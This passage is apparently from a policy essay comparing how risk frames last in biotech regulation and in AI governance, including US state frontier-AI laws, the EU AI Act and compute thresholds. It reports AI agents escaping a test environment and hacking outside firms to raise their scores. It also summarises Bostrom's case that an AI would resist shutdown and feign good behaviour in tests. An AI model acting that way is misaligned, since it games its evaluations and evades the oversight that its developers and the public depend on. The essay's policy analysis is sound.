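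A frame is also more likely to last if an organised group depends on it. European organic farmers and sellers of GM-free food have built businesses around the old category. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* describes a coalition of plant breeders, farmers, food processors and traders now challenging the reform. The NIH's strict rules had no comparable defenders, since they burdened the researchers who followed them. The European groups didn't prevent the reform, but organic farmers did keep edited crops out of organic production.

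Change is harder when no administrative body can revise the frame alone. The NIH could publish a proposal, consider comments and issue new rules. The European reform needed a proposal from the Commission, a vote in Parliament and the support of most governments, and it took almost eight years from the court ruling. The US Department of Agriculture is a counterexample, because it had the power to replace its own rule but took nearly 15 years to do so and then lost in court.

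A frame is also harder to undo if new evidence can't change what it covers. Each reassuring result about K-12 gave the NIH a reason to lower a containment level or exempt an experiment. Under the European definition, however, a plant would still count as genetically modified after thirty years of safe harvests, because the definition depends on how the plant was made. The new regulation is more flexible, since the Commission can revise the limits for category 1 as scientists learn more about the changes that occur in nature or through conventional breeding.

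Molecular manufacturing shows that a frame can last even when evidence could overturn it. Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that the technology didn't need free-roaming replicators. A successful experiment would have answered many of the chemists' objections, but few funders would pay for experiments.

| | NIH containment rules | EU GM category | US plant-pest trigger | Exclusion of molecular manufacturing |
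|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a statute or copied definition | No | Yes | Partly: an agency rule based on a law about plant pests | No |
| Organised group depends on it | No | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| No administrative body can revise it alone | No | Yes | No, but courts can block a change | No |
| Evidence can't change what falls under it | No | Yes | Partly: petitions can free individual plants | No |
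| How long it lasted | Mostly relaxed within 6 years | 36 years before the first large exemption | Since 1987, except 2020–2024 | Since the 1990s, apart from a few small projects |

The two clearest cases fit the pattern, but they can't show which of the four conditions mattered, because the European category met all of them and lasted while the NIH rules met none and didn't last. The other two cases show that a frame can survive for decades without clearly meeting most of the conditions.

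### Whether the lasting frames were right

Some frames may have lasted because they were right. This is probably why the NIH kept strict conditions for dangerous pathogens after relaxing many others. It may also best explain why molecular manufacturing stayed out of research budgets, since its exclusion had little institutional protection. If the chemists' doubts were largely correct, funders had a good reason to stay away that was unrelated to lock-in.

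The objection is weaker for GM crops. Verfassungsblog argues that decades of risk assessment of conventional genetic modification have identified no new hazards, and the National Research Council found in 2002 that gene transfer created no new category of risk. A correct account of the danger also wouldn't distinguish between two flax plants with the same mutation and herbicide tolerance.

Defenders of the category could reply that it protects choice as well as safety. Many Europeans regard GM food as unnatural and may reasonably want to avoid it even if it is harmless. This is a fair argument for labelling, but the new law requires labels on category 1 seed and not on the food made from it, so farmers will be able to avoid edited crops more easily than shoppers will.

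Lawmakers could have reconsidered the rules for plants with genes from unrelated species in 2026, but they kept them on the grounds that such plants "might bear specific risks associated to the transgene". They may have believed this, or they may have wanted to avoid a harder fight, since six governments opposed even the narrower reform.

The case for lock-in is much stronger for the simplest edited plants. In 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, concluded that the GM rules were "not fit for the purpose" of regulating plants made by targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis. The rules will still apply to them until July 2028, seven years after that conclusion.

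## The main frames of AI risk and who set them

Biologists wrote the Berg letter in 1974, before many people had an opinion about recombinant DNA. Nobody had a similar chance to frame the risks of AI first, because writers had been describing them for decades. When a wide public began to pay attention in 2023, at least four rival descriptions were already competing or soon appeared.

| Frame | Harm | Cause | Responsible | Remedy |
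|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human control and may kill everyone | Very capable systems pursue goals that nobody intended | Developers who build them before they know how to control them | Safety research, and limits or a halt on the most capable systems |
| Present harms | Discrimination, surveillance, exploited workers | Companies' choices and existing inequality | Companies that sell the systems and institutions that use them | Regulation, a public say in design, refusing some uses |
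| Race | A rival state gets ahead | Slow development at home | The rival, and politicians who hold back their own companies | Faster development, and export controls on the rival |
| Regulation as the danger | Stagnation, and cures and wealth that never arrive | Fear and precautionary rules | Regulators and campaigners | Leave development to markets |

### Loss of control and extinction

In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". Oldenburg and Papyshev trace this idea through the writers Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who thought machines would inevitably surpass people.

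In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in detail that highly intelligent machines could be dangerous. He argued that such a machine could have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever the goal, the machine would be more likely to achieve it if it gained resources and prevented people from switching it off. It might also behave well while it was weak, because that would be the best way to be trusted with more power, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to learn how to control such machines before anyone built one, and wanted rival projects to cooperate so that nobody would skip this step to finish first.

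Two public statements in 2023 brought this frame to a much larger audience. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

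According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the March letter, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement. It described a worse harm than the March letter did, but named no cause, no responsible party and no remedy beyond making the problem a priority. Because it offered only part of a frame, people who disagreed about the rest could easily sign it, including those building the systems.

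Later statements added details that earlier ones had left out. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right.

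### Present harms

Researchers who focus on present harms describe what they can already measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Around the same time, Virginia Eubanks wrote about automated decisions that hurt poor Americans, Safiya Noble about racism in search results, and Shoshana Zuboff about companies that profit from watching their users.

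These authors hold companies and their customers responsible, because people chose the training data and where to use the results. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose research philosophy, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it, includes refusing to build harmful systems even when they are technically possible. The extinction frame has no equivalent remedy, as its proponents usually aim to build powerful AI safely or to wait until someone can.

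Gebru and three co-authors answered the March 2023 letter within days. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports their objection that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them. The first part of this objection now looks much weaker. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score. The second part still has some force, since saying "the agents escaped" leaves out OpenAI's role.

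The two frames are logically compatible. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter by current and former employees of AI companies, lists inequality, misinformation and human extinction together. The frames are harder to combine in a regulator's budget, because the regulator must decide whether to hire people who audit lending software or people who test whether a model can deceive its developers.

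### The race, and regulation as the danger

The race frame presents AI chiefly as a contest between states, in which the main danger is falling behind. In 2017 China's government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world. American officials increasingly used the same language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended developing AI as capable as people at most mental work, through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

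In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, probably the best-known statement of the view that regulation is itself the danger. He argued that growth is the source of everything good, that more technology can solve any material problem, and that slowing AI would lead to deaths. His list of enemies included the precautionary principle, which European legislators had written into their law on GM crops.

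People who see regulation as the main danger often invoke the race with China as well, but the two frames support different policies. A Manhattan Project for AI would be an enormous government programme, and export controls restrict what companies can sell. People who mainly fear regulators should therefore object to both, though those more worried about China may welcome them.

The main frames of AI risk emerged within a few years of each other. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, and the best-known studies of bias and the first prominent statements describing AI as a race followed within about four years. All of these frames reached a mass audience at the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In terms of the urn model, the urn already held many balls of several colours when most people began to draw from it. If one frame eventually dominates AI policy, it probably won't be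 because it came first.

Many of the most influential descriptions of AI's dangers come from people who run the companies developing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, have both warned of extinction and of losing to China. By contrast, the biologists at Asilomar in 1975 were mostly academics, although a few had commercial interests.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

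In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only meeting on AI at the Californian conference centre that the biologists had used. The participants included leaders of AI laboratories and sceptics of extinction risk from AI, such as Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. They agreed on 23 voluntary guidelines for research and development, the Asilomar AI Principles.

Blue and Hogan argue that the meeting promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a key moral priority, and so drew attention away from present harms. They also object that the public had no part in setting the agenda and that the process strengthened the industry's control over how governments regulate it.

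Blue and Hogan's criticism about longtermism is only partly right. Just five of the principles deal with long-term issues, while thirteen deal with ethics and values such as privacy and shared benefits. But the institute's March 2023 letter relied on one of the long-term principles, quoting the principle that advanced AI might transform life on Earth and needs to be planned for accordingly.

Blue and Hogan's complaint about participation is stronger. The organisers knew, or could have known, how critics had judged the 1975 meeting, and they repeated its most criticised feature. None of the leading critics of present harms whom they name, such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Noble, attended or signed.

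Paul Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. The contrast between the wealthy backers of the AI meeting and the publicly funded scientists of 1975 is real but overstated, since Stanford had already applied for a patent on recombinant DNA and Berg knew about the application.

The more important difference may be that the NIH made the biologists' conclusions a condition of its grants within days, while no comparable funder required adherence to the AI principles. Companies paid for most of the largest models themselves.

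### Borrowed precedents

Asilomar is one of several precedents people use to argue about AI, and the most common is probably nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. These works cover four problems: how societies first respond to a powerful technology, how rival states avoid war, what international bodies could do, and how governments regulate safety at home.

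The nuclear analogy can support very different policies. Altman and two colleagues proposed an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Supporters of a race to develop AI prefer the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Andreessen's manifesto cites nuclear power as a technology that excessive caution ruined.

Many of the works Hatz reviews express doubt that an IAEA for AI would succeed. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software, private companies lead AI development, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree about the danger. Some researchers therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips used to train AI, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Chips are an imperfect equivalent of uranium, though, because people can copy a published model without the chips that trained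 it.

Nuclear history also shows that a country may reject controls it considers unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China might well see an agreement to freeze AI development at today's level the same way.

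Hatz concludes that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, shows what won't work and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is reasonable, but it means almost nothing could count against the analogy, since even a nuclear policy that doesn't suit AI is treated as a useful lesson. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, which probably excluded some of the analogy's harsher critics.

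At the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares four possible precedents.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less over time | No | No |
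| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer argues that the right precedent for governing AI depends on how the technology develops. If dangerous AI needs scarce equipment, nuclear-style controls might work. If AI poses little danger, governments could follow the open approach of the early internet, which is similar to what the software organisation Mozilla and others have proposed for AI. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, the rules for genetic engineering may be more relevant. The export controls on encryption are mainly a warning. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so companies made weak versions for foreign customers, and these left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

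In the table, Vermeer lists no military use for genetic engineering, explaining that the entry describes policy at the time of Asilomar and deliberately excludes biological weapons. David Baltimore also excluded them when he opened the 1975 conference. An early frame can last a long time, and almost fifty years later, people who look to Asilomar for lessons about AI can still adopt the agenda the biologists set there.

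Other writers compare AI with less alarming precedents. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the Industrial Revolution and the personal computer as well as nuclear weapons, and thinks all three comparisons are partly right. A government that sees AI as another Industrial Revolution will spend money on retraining workers, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe like nuclear war.

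### What senators heard

The Senate's first major discussions of generative AI may show whether these frames reached legislators. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six AI oversight hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses testified for about 15 hours. At the first three hearings, which were about general rules, five of the nine witnesses came from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft.

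Leach found that witnesses and senators shared the ideas that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were defending American values against China. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caution. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but might one day. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

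The belief that AI development was inevitable mattered most for regulation. Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the second hearing. Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but after mentioning the experts who wanted a pause, he said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared AI to a gold rush. He could thus accept much of the loss-of-control frame and still reject the remedy its supporters had proposed.

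Leach argues that industry spread these ideas and senators took them up, but the order of the remarks at the hearings weakens the evidence for this. Senator Cory Booker used the image of the AI genie being out of the bottle at the first hearing, four months before an Nvidia executive used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons also warned at the first hearing about AI that reinforced the Chinese system, while Leach's main industry example of that theme comes from the fifth. The shared vocabulary in the transcripts doesn't establish who influenced whom. Companies may have persuaded the senators earlier in private, or both may have picked up ideas that were already common in Washington.

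### Whether the race is an excuse

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes a stronger accusation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to resist regulation they dislike anyway. There is good evidence that they connect the race with regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and in the same document complained that state AI laws could weaken national security. Google described a global competition and asked for federal law to override state rules on the most capable models. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

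These documents show what the companies wanted and how they argued for it, but not that the companies were insincere, because people who really feared China would have written much the same thing.

Abiri's better argument is that, even granting the rivalry, deregulation would help to win it only if the lead lasted, rules seriously slowed development, and the gain in security exceeded the added risk. Abiri doubts all three. The gap in measured performance between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained through lax rules could soon disappear. As evidence that rules may not slow development much, Abiri relies largely on studies of environmental regulation, which often find small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is weaker because a three-month delay matters little to a car factory but could matter a great deal to an AI company.

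To someone who thinks the race is real, the narrow gap also means that even a short delay could give China the lead.

One reason to take the rivalry seriously is what Chinese leaders say. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but explains why others consider being first decisive. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one. The leading state might then be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines or block its missiles, and so dictate terms. Amodei made a simpler version of this argument to the Senate in 2023, saying that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share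 our values".

Rendall and colleagues reply that a race has three dangers: the United States might lose it, the fear of losing might start a war, and both sides might build something neither could control. They also say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could help create one.

The United States and China are rivals in AI, which both governments consider vital to national power, but it doesn't follow that safety rules would make either country lose. China is the country American companies most often cite as the reason to avoid regulation, yet competition only softened its own rules for generative AI. When China issued them in 2023, it dropped a plan to license every service, which scholars attribute partly to competition, but it kept compulsory security assessments and strict controls on content.

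### The arguments of 2026

A week after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that if AI automated AI research, capabilities could grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow this down deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

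The signatories treated the race as an obstacle to slowing down rather than a reason to hurry. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, they argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Any slowdown would therefore have to be collective, with a way for participants to check each other's compliance. In this version of the loss-of-control frame, competition is more at fault than any particular developer, which may help explain why so many developers could sign it.

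Politicians soon repeated the warning. On 4 August the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the letter and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September the sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents a "warning shot" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Gottheimer also cited the escapes, and the incidents alone might have produced similar statements, so the letter's own effect is hard to judge.

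Amodei went further than the letter in two essays, published in September and November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, not on a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block dangerous training. He opposed a general pause but wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

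Critics attacked Amodei as much as the plan. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Karpf did not want the industry to police itself. By the second essay, Amodei was saying much the same, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

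Karpf and Sacks distrusted the same person for similar reasons, but Karpf wanted public control of the companies and Sacks belonged to a camp that resists it. Sacks's charge is partly plausible. A large company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a small one, and a frame that makes careful developers part of the remedy suits a company that advertises its care. But Anthropic would have to obey the rules too, and we can't judge from its motives whether its models are dangerous. The biologists of 1974 also had interests in the rules they proposed.

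In late November, the leaders of the AI companies began to argue about a different kind of loss of control, in which people give it up voluntarily. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, let superintelligent AI make important decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against losing "agency and control", according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

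Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he distinguished AI that governs people from AI that performs tasks for them, and accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

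The distinction is clear for driving a car but less clear for many other tasks. A system that recommends which patients to treat first is performing a task, but if doctors always follow it, it is also deciding who gets treated. Bostrom's remedy, technical control, would not help, because the system could be working as its designers intended. This case would need a rule about which decisions people must make themselves. The dispute was also convenient for Wang and Altman, who could present themselves as defenders of humanity against a competitor without promising to build anything more slowly.

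Governments had taken up the language of control by then. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. His office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham planned to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

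The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most capable models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called its language the strongest on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is some evidence that China might agree to slow down, which many American supporters of the race frame assume it would never do, though an offer to negotiate limits would be much stronger evidence.

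## AI risk frames already written into laws and institutions

Three American states and the European Union had passed laws on the most capable AI models before company leaders and heads of government began arguing about human control in late 2026. Legislators writing such a law have to decide which models it covers, how much harm counts as a disaster and who must prevent one. The American legislators based most of these decisions on earlier texts.

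### How California's definition took shape

California's law SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). Both the word and the number had already appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies. The paper used "frontier" for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold.

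In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), although President Trump had revoked Biden's order eight months earlier. The order and the bill also list similar dangers. Biden's order mentioned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. SB 53 covers models that give expert help with such weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's or user's control.

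California had nearly passed a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold, plus a training cost of more than $100 million, and would have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to a disaster. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. This is unusually direct evidence that a frame influenced a bill, because the same organisation promoted both.

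Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because a law limited to the largest models might give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and differs mainly in its remedy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability.

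SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing such documents since 2023, and the legislators noted that this was already an industry practice. Much of the law's remedy therefore came from the industry, although campaigners had supplied much of the definition of the harm. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own rules.

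Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that technology companies can't be allowed to set their own safety rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A company can update its framework faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

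### Copying between the states

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill defined a disaster as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 used the same phrase and nearly the same numbers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California then lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50 and dropped the phrase.

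The first version of New York's bill also banned companies from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they replaced much of the text with text from California's law, which contains no such ban.

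| | California | New York, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue at which the heaviest duties apply | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | No revenue test |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 in a single incident | More than 50 in a single incident | No number |
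| Money lost | More than $1 billion in a single incident | More than $1 billion in a single incident | No number |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law very similar to California's in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Some of the wording is identical, including a clause quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that encourages disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices".

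Illinois adopted language from California's SB 53, and its main addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm, which Wilson Sonsini says will begin in 2028. California's committee had proposed compulsory audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them before passing SB 53.

Copying is a case of increasing returns, because a legislator can defend a definition more easily if another state already uses it. It also means the three laws aren't three independent judgements that 50 deaths or 10^26 operations is the right threshold.

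### What the definitions leave out

The American definitions leave out most of what researchers on present harms study. If a bank's model wrongly refused loans to 100,000 people because of their race, that would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because nobody would die and the model would not have built a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped control. A model that put a million people out of work would not count either, for the same reasons.

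The "single incident" condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The California Legislature also excluded falls in share prices and lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use.

Legislators have addressed some AI harms in laws separate from those on extinction risk. California passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025, and New York City already required employers to check hiring software for bias. As a result, different officials, with different budgets, handle extinction and discrimination.

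On a plain reading, SB 53 would not necessarily require a developer to report an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, even if the model exceeded the law's computing threshold. Loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

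Congress has considered changing some of this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft from June 2026 followed the state laws in many respects but dropped their requirements for a single incident and for actual harm. It would therefore have covered some escapes in which nobody was hurt, though it left out the clause about deception.

The EU's definition is much broader. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a significant effect on the EU market caused by a model's reach, or by actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Its preamble mentions discrimination and disinformation as well as weapons and loss of control. The definition is broad partly because the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, was organised around uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and negotiators added the rules for the most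 capable models after the release of ChatGPT.

In practice the difference is smaller. The voluntary code that most large developers use to comply with the EU rules requires them to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match California's list. European companies that sell hiring software have separate duties under another part of the Act.

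### The compute threshold

A compute threshold resembles the process-based triggers in GM law because it depends on how developers made a model rather than on what the model can do. Its practical advantages are that a company can estimate a model's compute before training starts, and a small company can be confident that the law doesn't apply to it.

California's count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A model that used 7 × 10^25 operations in its original training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and therefore exceed the threshold. New York uses the same threshold. The EU counts all the computing developers use to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. None of these counts includes the operations a finished model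 uses when it works longer on a question.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it comparable with California's count. The strongest Claude models may still have used more, but some of the world's most capable models fell outside California's definition of a frontier model.

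This could happen because developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now would need 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years.

| Years later | Operations needed | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
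|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | On the line | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that now needs exactly 10^26 operations drops below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore keeps a capability covered for only about 15 months longer. By December 2026, a developer could have used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to match a model that was exactly at California's threshold when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

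The sixfold figure is an average, and some gains depend on scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor in bigger models, so a small developer may gain less than the table suggests. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a tenfold drop would take just over two years.

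Under SB 53, a company with one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but most of its duties apply only to models above that threshold. A company with no model above it has none of these duties, however capable its models are. California's legislators partly anticipated this, writing that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary.

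Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That expectation makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

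California's officials can't change the threshold themselves. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature any changes in the definition. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new threshold by regulation, so California lost some flexibility when it chose the milder bill. New York's threshold is also in its statute. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself unless Parliament or the member states object, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt.

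California's officials must also consider whether outsiders could check which models a new definition covers. This is a serious problem for definitions based on computing power, because AI companies usually keep secret how much they use, and public estimates of Anthropic's total had been too high.

Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that laboratories use it to set common limits. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but warned that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would barely distinguish them, and might encourage companies to use more reinforcement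 learning. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what a model can do, whether it can escape monitoring and how much it contributes to building its successors. These would be closer to product-based triggers, but officials would have to trust the tests.

### Institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety. Scientists at the institutes tested the most capable models for dangerous abilities, with the cooperation of the companies that developed them.

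In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The institute continued to work on loss of control under its new name. It kept testing models, and that July it launched a £15 million programme of research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers on discrimination lost more, because bias was now outside the institute's focus.

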